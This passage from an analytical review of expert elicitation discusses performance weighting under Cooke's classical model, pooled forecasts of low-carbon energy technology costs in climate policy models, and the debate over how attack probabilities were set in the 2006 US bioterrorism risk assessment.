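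How the analyst combines the experts' estimates may matter more than how the experts are weighted. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as using the median of an equal-weight pool of their distributions, and 1.65 times as large as using the median of a performance-weighted pool. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling whole distributions. Performance weights improved on equal weights by about 13%, but this was measured on questions that had helped to set the weights.

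For one test question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the medians of both pools were close to 200. A few extreme answers can distort an average, and Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found the errors of expert point forecasts so fat-tailed that averaging more of them may not help.

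The same data are evidence against averaging experts' quantiles, which the IDEA protocol recommends. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged interval is 5 to 6, which is just as narrow but lies outside both experts' intervals. Colson and Cooke report that distributions made by averaging quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies.

Weighting experts this way assumes that some are more skilled than others, not just luckier. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. Shuffling spreads a consistently good expert's answers across the panel, so if skill exists, the real panel should contain better scores than its shuffled versions. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score beat at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Luck alone would produce two or three such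 studies. Cooke and colleagues expect that luck could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of panels.

The shuffling shows that some experts consistently do better on the seed questions, but not that the same experts do better on the target questions. A good average result across studies also doesn't show that the weights in a particular study are reliable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions the analysts held back.

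### Discussion or correction instead of weights

SHELF relies on discussion and does not need test scores. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, put ten seed questions about motor neurone disease to three specialists, first individually and then in a SHELF meeting. The performance weights for each question were based on the experts' answers to the other nine. The classical model's medians were closest to the truth, with a squared-error score of 14.7 against 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights. SHELF did best on both measures based on the whole distribution. However, it had the advantage of going second, when the experts had already thought about the questions and could see one another's anonymous answers. The study also had only three experts, which is a very small sample.

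One of the three experts got no weight, mainly because of four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages. Without those four, this expert would have had the largest weight, at 45%. In the meeting, the expert's answers to the four questions moved into line with the others'. Discussion can uncover a misunderstanding that a formula would only penalize, so it is worth talking through the seed questions before trusting weights that exclude somebody.

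Another approach keeps all the experts but corrects their estimates. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposed a Bayesian model for this. Broadly, such a model treats the expert's overconfidence as an unknown, estimates it from questions with known answers, and adjusts the expert's distributions for the target. This is attractive when a whole panel is overconfident, because weighting can only favor some of the experts' intervals over others, and all of them are too narrow. But it again raises the question of whether a correction estimated from one set of questions suits another.

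### How many seed questions are enough

Most of the newer Delft studies used about ten seed questions. Williams and colleagues report that Clemen thought the method probably needs more than ten to work well. Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements, which is more than any expert would agree to make.

The two sides have different tasks in mind. Ten questions are enough to identify an expert whose 90% intervals miss more than half the time, and the Delft panels contain many such experts. But ten questions are too few to separate a good expert from a slightly better one, and the classical model weights experts as if they were enough. In the example, A had five misses in 20 and B had seven. Two equally good experts could easily differ by that much, yet A's calibration score is ten times B's. Cooke and colleagues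 found that panels with more seed questions showed clearer differences between experts, but the correlations were modest, between 0.3 and 0.4.

An expert's score also depends on the number of questions. An expert with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 on 20 questions scores about 0.000001, while one with the same proportions on ten questions (3, 2, 2 and 3) scores 0.002. Scores from studies with different numbers of questions are therefore not comparable unless the analyst recalculates them with the same *N*.

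### Seed questions that share a cause

The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose eight questions are about the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, and attacks surge worldwide for a reason nobody foresaw. The true values will then fall toward the upper end of every expert's distributions for all eight regions, and the formula will count eight separate errors for a well calibrated expert whose only mistake was not foreseeing the surge.

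*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, October 2026) describes how large the distortion can be and how to reduce it. The simplest correction replaces *N* in the formula with an effective number of questions, which is smaller when their answers tend to move together. Existing software had a setting that did this, but nobody had given a statistical reason for choosing its value. In simulations with 20 strongly dependent questions, the uncorrected score fell below 0.05 for 25% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the correct 5%. With 100 questions, the figure was 68%. The correction reduced both figures to roughly 10%. Adding questions of the same kind helps less and less. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent questions.

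If the 20 questions in the example are worth only ten, the correction reverses the government's decision:

| | 20 independent questions | Worth 10 independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| A's calibration score | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| B's calibration score | 0.026 | 0.20 |
| B's weight | 28% | 58% |
| Pooled mean damage | $24bn | $32bn |
| Saving from the $1bn safeguard | $0.76bn | $1.03bn |

Neither expert has changed a single answer. The evidence that A is better calibrated has become weaker, so B's narrower intervals count for more.

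Halving the effective number of questions is realistic. Calleo examined a panel on political violence whose 21 seed questions were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and a panel on terrorism and conflict whose 18 were equivalent to about 13. Other reasonable assumptions about which questions resemble each other gave between 8 and 15 for the political violence panel. All 15 experts who answered every question on that panel had uncorrected scores below 0.001, and one of them held 98% of the weight. The correction cut that share to 85%, but the panel still performed poorly, since only that expert came near a score of 0.05. Across 45 published studies, halving the effective number of questions moved more than 5% of the weight in 44% of studies but changed the top expert in only 9%.

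In the simulations, the corrected scores produced pooled forecasts that were about as good as those from the uncorrected scores or slightly worse, because the experts whom the uncorrected scores penalized too heavily were mostly poor forecasters anyway. The cut-off had a much larger effect. Performance weights without it had errors 14 to 19% below those of equal weights on new questions, and adding it removed most of that gain. These results count against the cut-off, at least in simulated panels of eight, although Cooke's argument that experts do best by being honest no longer applies without it.

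Dependence between questions also weakens the cross-validation results. A random split can put related questions in both the set used to weight experts and the set used to test those weights. If the same surprise affects both sets, an expert who happened to anticipate it gets a high weight and then also does well on the test. Calleo suggests keeping related questions together when splitting them. Nobody has yet repeated the test on the 49 studies this way, so the 42 wins probably overstate the case for performance weights by an unknown amount.

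### Seed questions about an adversary

The classical model has also been tried in counterterrorism. In *Calibration of Expert Judgments in Counterterrorism Risk Assessment*, Bier describes a project she led for CREATE, a centre for research on terrorism risk at the University of Southern California. She drew up seed questions whose answers she could check in terrorism databases and asked experts for their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The Delft records list seven experts and ten questions.

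Bier compared performance weights, including Cooke's, with a simple correction that widened the experts' intervals until 90% of them contained the true values, then combined them with equal weights. She judged each method by how wide its intervals were and whether they contained the true values. Most methods were more accurate than an individual expert, but her summary doesn't include figures or identify the best method, and the data remain unpublished. The widened intervals were bound to do well on the questions used to widen them, so a fair comparison would need new questions.

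The harder problem is choosing seed questions that test the relevant knowledge. Cooke insists on questions from the experts' own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* recounts an early experiment that supports him, in which teachers at a technical institute were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions. Questions drawn from terrorism databases are within a terrorism expert's field, but the databases record attacks that took place, not those that a safeguard deterred. A model of deterrence needs estimates of how an adversary's decision changes when an attack becomes harder or the punishment more severe. An expert who remembers the number of bombings in each region may have no idea why a group chose one target over another, yet the classical model would still give that expert's view of deterrence a large weight.

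A better seed question would ask about a choice the adversary made after the defences changed. For example, an analyst could pick a country that had fortified its embassies and ask what share of the attacks on its diplomats over the next three years took place away from the embassies. The answer is on record, and estimating it well takes some understanding of how attackers respond. A seed question could also ask what a group thought its chances were, if captured documents show this. Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to imagine the experiment they would like to run, because somebody has often run a similar one without publishing it. In security, the unpublished evidence might be an exercise in which officials played the attackers, or an agency's file on abandoned plots.

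Test questions about the future are safer than questions about the past, which a well-read expert may answer from memory, according to a guide to the classical model cited by Williams and colleagues. If the questions are about rare attacks, however, the analyst might wait years for the answers.

Good test questions about an adversary are scarce, and the answers to several about the same group or period would not be independent. An analyst may have to choose between twenty questions that test knowledge of statistics and five that test knowledge of the adversary. Five are too few to justify small differences in weight, but they might still show that an expert understands little about the subject. If no such questions exist, a model can rely less on direct judgements of what the adversary will do. Woo (2021), in *Expert Judgement in Terrorism Risk Assessment*, argues that game theory and adversarial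 risk analysis can reduce but not remove the need for expert judgement.

The game still needs a distribution for *k*/*v*, the attacker's costs relative to the value of success, and its other inputs need different seed questions. Insured losses from past attacks would make good seed questions for the damage *L*, and trials of similar devices would work for the chance that an attack gets past the safeguard. Weights based on those questions should apply only to those inputs. Estimating insured losses well doesn't show that an expert can estimate *k*/*v*, and without relevant seed questions the analyst has no better reason to weight experts unequally on *k*/*v* than to weight them equally.

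## Energy technology costs in climate policy models

Climate policy is one of the few fields in which experts' estimates have gone into large models and some of the true values have since become known. Around 2010, three research groups, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass), Harvard, and the Italian research institute Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM), asked specialists what low-carbon technologies would cost. To learn how far government research could lower those costs, the groups asked for estimates under several research budgets.

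*Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies*, by Baker, Bosetti and colleagues, combines thirteen of these surveys, which together contain 165 completed questionnaires or interviews from fewer than 120 people. The surveys cover solar panels, nuclear power, liquid biofuels, electricity from biomass (bioelectricity), and carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide at a power plant and stores it underground.

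### Putting thirteen surveys on a common footing

The groups had asked about different quantities. For solar power, FEEM asked for the levelized cost, which is the lifetime cost of a plant divided by the electricity it produces. Harvard and UMass asked about components, such as the price and efficiency of the panels. An analyst can calculate a levelized cost from its components but not the reverse, so Baker and colleagues converted all the estimates to levelized costs.

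Converting panel prices into electricity costs required further assumptions. A panel price of $0.75 per watt becomes $0.17 per kilowatt-hour with UMass's figure for the cost of everything except the panels, and $0.28 with the Harvard experts' average figure. Baker and colleagues also applied FEEM's assumption that a solar plant produces 12% of what it would produce running at full power all the time. Most of the American experts would have chosen a higher percentage. At 20%, the $0.17 would fall to about $0.10. Each of these choices changes the estimate by more than the median 20% reduction that the experts expected from raising the research budget by one level.

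The dates differed too. UMass had asked about 2050 and the others about 2030. Baker and colleagues moved the UMass estimates back by assuming that costs fall at a constant rate *m*, so that

*c*₂₀₃₀ = *c*₂₀₅₀ × e²⁰ᵐ.

*m* is calculated from published data on how fast production of each technology grows and how much its cost falls as production grows. For solar power, *m* is 0.0302, which makes the 2030 cost 1.83 times the 2050 cost. For nuclear power, *m* is 0.0022, which makes the 2030 cost less than 5% higher than the 2050 cost. The UMass solar figures for 2030 therefore combine expert judgement with a historical trend, and the formula includes no uncertainty about the trend.

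Budgets were the hardest to reconcile. Each group had a low, a middle and usually a high budget, but UMass's middle budget for solar research was $140m a year, less than the low budgets of FEEM ($171m) and Harvard ($205m). Harvard's high budget was $4.1bn. Baker and colleagues matched budgets by label, regardless of amount, because they suspected that experts respond to a doubling of the budget in much the same way whether it starts from $20m or $200m. If they are right, the surveys are of little help to a research ministry that needs to know what a particular sum would buy.

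Harvard and FEEM had collected 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, while UMass had asked for the probability that costs would reach certain values. Two standard families of curves could fit fewer than 60% of the Harvard and FEEM answers exactly, because many were too lopsided. Baker and colleagues instead drew a smooth curve through each expert's points, which required a lowest and a highest possible cost. They extrapolated these limits from the quantiles. An expert who gave 10, 15 and 30 cents, for example, would get limits of 6.7 and 60 cents, so a cost of 6 cents would have zero probability even though the expert never ruled it out.

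Baker and colleagues combined the experts' probability distributions by linear pooling. They weighted experts equally within each group and then weighted the groups equally, so an expert in a small group counted for more than one in a large group. Many of the experts' distributions hardly overlapped, which gave the pooled distributions several peaks. The peaks could have reflected rival schools of thought, such as experts who believed in small mass-produced reactors and experts who didn't. Baker and colleagues thought overconfidence was a more likely explanation and smoothed each pooled distribution into a single peak. Smoothing preserves the main quantiles but moves probability to values between the peaks that most of the experts had considered unlikely.

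Harvard and FEEM had asked experts about three types of nuclear reactor. Baker and colleagues drew a cost for each type at random and kept the cheapest, assuming the market would do the same. The expected value of the lowest of three uncertain costs is generally lower than that of any one of them, so this step alone made nuclear power look cheaper.

The groups disagreed about where research money would reduce costs most. FEEM's experts put solar power first. Harvard's put CCS first and nuclear power last, while UMass's put nuclear power first and solar power last. In most of the Harvard and FEEM surveys, more than half of the variance in the pooled distribution came from differences between the experts' means. When two experts' ranges don't overlap, at least one of the ranges must miss the true value.

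### How the surveys shaped the answers

Some of the disagreement came from the way the groups ran the surveys. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) analysed 19 energy surveys with 215 experts. Experts surveyed in person gave wider ranges and lower best-case costs than those surveyed by post or online. Larger research budgets lowered the experts' median and best-case cost estimates but had no effect on their confidence.

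That average may combine two opposite effects that *Energy technology expert elicitations for policy* reports from the Harvard and FEEM data. When the same Harvard expert considered a larger budget, the range narrowed by about 10% relative to the median. FEEM's experts widened theirs by about 39% when the budget doubled. Harvard had asked its experts to design their own research programmes, and people may be more certain about their own plans. But the two groups also asked about different quantities on different continents, so nobody can isolate the cause.

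Experts' estimates of nuclear power costs varied with their employer. In a meta-analysis of three nuclear surveys, compared with academics, experts from public institutions expected costs to be 14% higher and experts from industry expected them to be 32% higher. Industry experts may know more about construction problems, or they may gain from high estimates. The solar surveys showed no such effect on the central estimates.

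The Harvard and FEEM researchers checked for self-interest by asking experts to rate their own knowledge of each branch of their technology and to divide a research budget among the branches. They found little sign that experts favoured the branches they knew best. But each survey covered only one field, so the test could not detect whether, for example, nuclear engineers favoured nuclear over solar research.

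Online surveys cost at least 40% less than interviews, and the two groups used a workshop to check whether the surveys had missed anything that interviews would have captured. Of the 60 experts who had answered the nuclear surveys, 18 met for a day and a half after the Fukushima accident. Very few changed their estimates. In discussion, however, the experts disagreed about whether Fukushima counted as a "major radioactivity release", a phrase in the questionnaire that the researchers had thought was clear.

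### GCAM, MARKAL_US and WITCH

Bosetti, Marangoni and colleagues (2015), in *Sensitivity to Energy Technology Costs*, ran the combined estimates through three integrated assessment models, which generally link the economy and the energy system to greenhouse gas emissions. GCAM divides the world into 14 regions and finds the prices at which supply meets demand, in five-year steps. Technologies compete for market share on cost, and the model assumes no foresight. MARKAL_US covers only the United States and finds the cheapest way to meet the country's energy needs up to 2050, assuming a single planner who knows the future.

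Of the three models, only WITCH has regions that respond strategically to one another. Each region chooses its investments to maximise its own welfare, and in the non-cooperative solution no region could do better by changing its plan alone (a Nash equilibrium). Regions affect one another through emissions, fuel markets and shared technical knowledge, so one region can free-ride on another's emission cuts.

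The study left out much of this strategic behaviour. The climate policy runs capped world emissions and let the cuts happen wherever they were cheapest. Technology costs came from the experts, whereas WITCH normally makes some of them depend on the regions' own research and experience. The runs can therefore show how technology costs affect the price of meeting a climate target, but not whether countries would agree to the target.

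Bosetti and colleagues drew 740 combinations of eight inputs. Five of the inputs were costs, and the other three were the efficiency of biofuel production, the efficiency of bioelectricity production, and the energy that CCS consumes. They ran each combination without a climate policy, with a moderate limit on emissions, and with a strict limit.

| Cost in 2030 | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
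| Solar power, per kWh | $0.02 | $0.09 | $0.45 |
| Nuclear power, per kW of capacity | $385 | $1,534 | $5,728 |
| Biofuels, per gallon of petrol equivalent, excluding biomass | $0.22 | $1.57 | $10.56 |
| Bioelectricity, per kWh, excluding biomass | $0.01 | $0.04 | $0.23 |
| CCS, extra cost per kW of capacity | $5 | $2,019 | $3,920 |

Bosetti and colleagues spread the draws across the whole range of costs instead of following the experts' probabilities. The experts thought very cheap nuclear power unlikely, but it could change the results greatly, and ordinary random draws would have produced too few such cases to study. For every cost except that of CCS, they gave the same probability to any two ranges whose ends had the same ratio, so a nuclear cost between $500 and $1,000 came up as often as one between $2,000 and $4,000. This technique, importance sampling, lets an analyst restore the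 experts' probabilities afterwards by giving more weight to runs whose costs the experts considered more likely. Bosetti and colleagues explain this reweighting for choosing research portfolios, but do not describe applying it to their sensitivity measures.

### Which costs drove the results

They ranked the inputs by three measures, each between 0 and 1. One is variance-based: the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the input were known. The second compares whole distributions:

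δ = ½ E[ ∫ |*f*(*y*) − *f*(*y*|*x*)| d*y* ].

Here *f*(*y*) is the density of the output *y* over all runs, *f*(*y*|*x*) is its density when the input has the value *x*, and E is the average over the possible values of *x*. δ is zero if knowing the input would not change the distribution of the output. The third measure does the same with cumulative probabilities, adding the largest amount by which one curve rises above the other to the largest amount by which it falls below. The last two measures can detect an input that changes the output's uncertainty without changing its average, which the variance-based measure would miss.

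Without a climate policy, the cost of nuclear power had the largest effect on world emissions in both GCAM and WITCH, because cheap reactors displace coal and gas. The effect was much larger in GCAM, where some combinations of costs kept emissions near their 2015 level all century and others doubled them by 2100.

When emissions are limited, the output of interest is the cost of meeting the limit. Nuclear power still ranked first in GCAM, but biofuels ranked first in WITCH, where they are the main way to cut transport emissions. Bioelectricity also mattered under strict limits, because a biomass plant with CCS can remove carbon dioxide from the air. In each model, the leading inputs were the same under both limits, and changing the discount rate did not alter the top two.

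The models differ mainly in how easily one technology can replace another. In GCAM, nuclear power takes over most electricity markets within a few decades when it costs $385 per kilowatt. WITCH restricts such rapid shifts and limits how much wind and solar power the grid can absorb. Renewables supply up to 60% of the world's electricity in GCAM if they are cheap enough, but never more than 20% in WITCH, even at the lowest solar cost. The grid limit partly explains solar power's modest rank in WITCH.

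In MARKAL_US, no single cost had much effect on emissions. The model includes American policies that require certain amounts of biofuel and renewable power whatever they cost. The variance-based measure was close to zero for every input, but the other two measures were not. Bosetti and colleagues attribute this difference to interactions between inputs. Some of it may be noise, because those two measures cannot be negative, so random variation among 740 runs will push both above zero even for an irrelevant input.

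Bosetti and colleagues conclude that funders of energy research should not neglect advanced nuclear power, and they make a similar case for biofuels and bioelectricity. The ranking only partly supports this advice, because it shows how much a technology's cost matters but not how far research would lower that cost. The value of research depends on both, and Harvard's experts ranked nuclear power last on the second.

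### Research portfolios that withstand disagreement

A government has to set its research budget before it learns what technologies will cost, but decision makers in WITCH and MARKAL_US foresee costs perfectly. In *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff (2023) instead had the government set its budget before costs were known. They calculated the expected costs of climate damage, research and cutting emissions for all 243 combinations of low, middle and high spending on the five technologies. They multiplied research spending by four to account for its opportunity cost.

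The study took emissions and the cost of cutting them from GCAM, and climate damage from three other models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, which give different estimates of the harm from warming. It kept the UMass, Harvard and FEEM estimates separate, which gave nine combinations of damage model and expert group. It discarded a portfolio only if another one did at least as well under all nine and better under at least one. This avoids having to weight the expert groups or the damage models.

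With a carbon tax that starts at $125 a tonne and rises by 3% a year, only 16 of the 243 portfolios remained, and all 16 had high spending on solar power and bioelectricity. There were 37 left with a $50 tax and 56 with no climate policy. Weaker policies allow more warming, so the disagreement about damage matters more.

Under almost any weighting of the three expert groups, the best level of spending on nuclear research was high with DICE and medium with FUND or PAGE. The $125 tax keeps warming below 2.5°C. With that much warming, FUND shows a net benefit to the world, partly from better harvests, and PAGE assumes that adaptation prevents most economic losses, while in DICE damage rises with the square of the temperature. High spending on nuclear research costs about five times as much as high spending on solar research, so it pays off only if moderate warming is expensive. The experts'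 cost estimates alone would not have revealed this disagreement between the damage models.

The method protects a government against picking the wrong expert group, but not against an error that all three groups share. If every group overestimated the future cost of solar power, all nine combinations would contain the same mistake. The portfolios also leave out wind power because the groups had no surveys linking its cost to research spending.

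### The forecasts against observed costs

The experts did share an error, as Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) found in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They compared earlier forecasts with actual 2019 costs for six technologies: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell for making hydrogen. They tested both expert surveys and simple statistical models, which assume that costs fall by a steady percentage each year (Moore's law) or with each doubling of cumulative production (Wright's law).

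Actual costs fell outside the experts' 90% ranges much more often than outside the statistical models' ranges. The models' medians were also closer to actual costs for five of the six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than actual costs. The exception was nuclear power, where Kanyako and colleagues note that experts had expected more progress than took place.

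Five misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because government support and growing markets lowered the cost of several of these technologies at once. Calleo makes the same point about seed questions that share a cause. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that it studied related technologies over a particular period.

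Experts have sometimes overestimated the future cost of wind power by a wide margin. In a 2015 survey, they gave a low estimate that they thought had only a 10% chance of being too high. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, found that by 2019–20 both onshore and offshore wind had become cheaper than that. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 for *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs by 2050*, and the new forecasts for 2050 were half the old ones.

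The cost of solar power had already fallen faster than the experts expected by the time Baker and colleagues finished combining the surveys. Panel prices fell by a factor of about four between 2008 and 2012. By 2012, the levelized cost had reached $0.17 under the more favourable of the two assumptions about other equipment. That was about the median that the three groups had forecast for 2030 with a low research budget.

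As a group, the Harvard solar experts gave a wide range of forecasts. In *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions*, Anadón, Baker and Bosetti calculated the yearly fall in panel costs that the experts' answers implied for 2010 to 2030. It ranged from 0.1% to 4.7%, compared with 2.7% to 4.6% in 20-year stretches of past data. Even a fall of 4.7% a year would cut costs by only 62% over 20 years, whereas they fell by about 75% between 2008 and 2012, though part of that fall came before the experts' starting date of 2010.

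The survey questions may have contributed to the error. Most asked experts to isolate the effect of public research, while much of the actual fall in costs came from mass production and growing experience. An expert could estimate the effect of research correctly and still give a figure far from the observed cost. Climate modelers needed forecasts that covered all causes, so they used the answers for a purpose that did not quite match the questions.

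Statistical models can't fully replace experts, because a cost trend doesn't show what extra research on one technology would achieve. The models also need a production history, which new technologies lack. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches. They asked experts how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised, then used data on existing technologies to convert the answers into rates of cost decline. For two kinds of solar power and onshore wind, 83–100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. All three had well-known histories, so a test on a technology whose costs are still unknown would be more convincing.

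### Whether the ranking survives

If all the experts' ranges were too narrow by the same factor, the ranking of inputs might not change. In a model whose output responds linearly to its inputs, widening every range by the same factor increases each input's contribution by the same proportion. Bosetti and colleagues' draws also spanned a much wider range than a typical expert's. The lowest solar cost they tried was $0.02 per kilowatt-hour, less than an eighth of the 2014 figure of $0.17, so the runs allowed for a large unexpected fall in cost.

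Where the ranges lie is a bigger concern, especially for nuclear power, the input that ranked first. In half of the draws, its cost was below $1,534 per kilowatt, while the pooled Harvard and FEEM estimates were around $5,000. The 2005 cost was about $2,860 in GCAM and $4,251 in WITCH, so in half of the runs the assumed cost was at least 46% below the 2005 figure in GCAM and 64% below it in WITCH. Since then, nuclear power has made less progress than experts expected.

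The results might have differed if the draws had run from $3,000 to $8,000, centred near $5,000 and again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Emissions in WITCH respond almost linearly to the nuclear cost in dollars, and the standard deviation of that cost would fall only from $1,500 to about $1,400. Nuclear power would therefore keep most of its influence in WITCH if the response stayed linear. Emissions in GCAM respond more steeply when nuclear power is cheap. If they depended on the logarithm of the cost, the new range would reduce nuclear power's contribution to the variance to about an eighth of its original size. The true reduction would probably be greater, because GCAM builds almost no new reactors at $5,700 and further cost increases would make no difference.

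Nuclear power's first place is therefore fairly secure in WITCH but doubtful in GCAM. A different range of solar costs could change solar power's rank in GCAM, but in WITCH the limit on renewables would restrict solar power however cheap it became. Wind power is in neither ranking because it was not one of the eight inputs, although its costs later turned out very different from what the experts expected.

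Reweighting the 740 runs towards the costs that now seem likely could check part of this without running the models again. This should work well for solar power, since more than 200 runs have solar costs below $0.05. Only about 100 runs have nuclear costs above $4,000 and none exceeds $5,728, so a proper test of expensive nuclear power would need new runs.

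## Attack probabilities in the US bioterrorism risk assessment

Terrorists try to get around a government's plans, a problem the energy experts did not face in forecasting the cost of technologies. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, for which experts estimated the probability of each choice that terrorists might make. Two years later a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected several faults. The dispute that followed was largely about whether experts should supply attack probabilities directly or a model should derive them.

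### An event tree with 17 stages

A 2004 presidential directive ordered a new assessment every two years to guide biodefence spending. Battelle, a research contractor, based the first one on probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear safety. The method's main tool is the event tree, a branching diagram in which each path from the first event to the last is one scenario. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the scenario's probability, and multiplying that by the harm gives the scenario's contribution to the risk.

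The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* lists all 17 stages of the tree. At twelve of them the terrorists made a choice, such as how often to attack, which of eight kinds of target to pursue, which of 28 biological agents to use, and how to acquire, produce and spread it. The other five were chances for the authorities to intercept the plot or detect the attack. Most probabilities could depend on the outcomes of earlier stages, so the full tree for one agent needed more than 5,000 of them. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five members of the committee.

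The experts gave a distribution over the probability of each branch rather than a single number, so an expert could, for example, call 10% and 30% equally plausible. A computer then drew 500 versions of each agent's tree and calculated the expected deaths, with a range. The committee thought the distributions were an unnecessary complication, because the expected deaths depend only on the average probability, which is 20% in this example. DHS replied that without them its leaders would have taken the ranking of agents as certain. Each side was partly right, because the average is enough to rank the agents but doesn't show how uncertain the ranking is.

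That ranking was the assessment's main product, and DHS intended it to reveal gaps in the country's defences and help shift investment. The published risks were relative, scaled so that the averages for all 28 agents summed to one. DHS said the White House had wanted relative risks. But a programme that halved the risk from every agent would not change the relative risks or the ranking, so they could not show whether the programme was worth its price.

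### The committee's objection

Event trees suit earthquakes and equipment failures, which do not respond to precautions, but terrorists can watch the defences and look for a weakness. In the committee's view, the probability that an adversary chooses some course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

An expert's estimate of how likely terrorists are to choose anthrax applies only to the defences the expert has in mind. If the government then buys more anthrax vaccine, the tree can show fewer deaths from an anthrax attack, but the probability that terrorists choose anthrax stays the same unless someone changes the experts' answers. The calculation therefore leaves out both the attacks that the vaccine deters and those it diverts to other agents, which is a serious fault in an assessment meant to guide such purchases.

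Parnell and colleagues also argue from the attacks of September 11, 2001. They say experts asked beforehand would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aeroplanes as the weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is less convincing, because any tree with many branches gives each path a small probability, but the total over all paths need not be small. The plot would have ranked low only if the experts had thought it unlikely compared with other plots. A model of the attackers' choices would also have left it out if nobody had listed aeroplanes among the weapons.

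### An attacker who picks the deadliest agent

The committee proposed three models that calculate the attacker's choice. One is a decision tree that treats the actions of the terrorists and the government as decisions, and factors such as acquiring the agent, detecting the attack and the number of casualties as matters of chance. Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, published a model of this kind with Smith and Moxley in 2010. The same journal published a reply, Ezell and Collins (2010), *Response to Parnell, Smith, and Moxley, Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*.

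An example with invented figures for three agents shows how such a model can change a risk ranking. The analyst solves the tree by calculating the expected deaths from each agent and assuming that the attacker picks the one with the most.

| Agent | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths if used | Experts' probability that it is used | Risk with experts' probabilities | Risk with an optimising attacker |
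|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 100 | 50 | 60% | 30 | 0 |
| Y | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 30% | 60 | 0 |
| Z | 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 10% | 50 | 500 |

Agent Y poses the greatest risk under the experts' probabilities. If the model assumes an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, that attacker always uses agent Z, which then accounts for all of the risk.

The best defence also changes. Suppose the government can afford only one vaccine, against Y or Z, and either would cut deaths from its agent by 80%. With the experts' probabilities, the Y vaccine saves 48 expected lives per attack and the Z vaccine saves 40. Against the optimising attacker, the Y vaccine saves nobody, because the attacker would use Z anyway. The Z vaccine makes the attacker switch to Y, which lowers expected deaths from 500 to 200.

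Another of the committee's models adds the government's response after an attack. The National Academies describe it as prescriptive, meaning that it suggests sensible investments rather than predicting what terrorists will do. If its figures for success and deaths are right, an attacker whose aim differs from the one modeled cannot do more expected damage than the model assumes.

### The department's reply

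In response to a draft of the committee's report, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed the terrorists' aims and how they make decisions, so the probabilities already accounted for an intelligent adversary. By DHS's account, one committee member had argued at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. The reply addresses the criticism that the assessment ignored what terrorists want, but it does not explain how the probabilities would change after the government bought a vaccine.

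DHS had a better argument against assuming an optimising attacker. Such an attacker knows which choices will kill the most people, which even the US government's own models cannot always predict. Terrorists act on the consequences they expect, which may be quite different from the true ones. Suppose the attacker in the example wrongly thinks that Z has only a 1% chance of success, and so expects 100 deaths from it. The attacker will use Y, and the vaccine against Z will save nobody. The vaccine against Y cuts the deaths the attacker expects from Y to 40, so the attacker switches to Z, and the true expected deaths rise from 200 to 500.

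A model must therefore include the attacker's beliefs as well as the facts, and DHS doubted that anyone could find out what those beliefs were. The committee had said that choosing data sources was outside the scope of its report, so this problem remained unsolved.

DHS also said that a simpler scoring exercise it had run in parallel confirmed 75–80% of the priorities. The two analyses probably relied on much of the same information, so their agreement is poor evidence that the attack probabilities were right.

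To support its reply, DHS commissioned a note from Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, the director of CREATE, the terrorism research centre that had tried out Cooke's weights. They concede that attack probabilities are by far the hardest part of a terrorism risk analysis. But they argue that every probability depends on what the expert knows and assumes, and that probabilities about terrorists are no different in principle. An analyst can ask experts for probabilities under present defences and ask again when somebody proposes a new defence. Comparisons are also easier than absolute figures. Many experts who could not estimate the probability of a radiological attack would still call it more likely than a nuclear one.

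Asking the experts again works when the government is considering one or two defences, but it is hardly practical when the tree has thousands of probabilities per agent and there are many possible investments. Each new answer would also be a direct guess at how much a defence deters terrorists, and nobody could check whether it was consistent with what the same expert believed about their aims.

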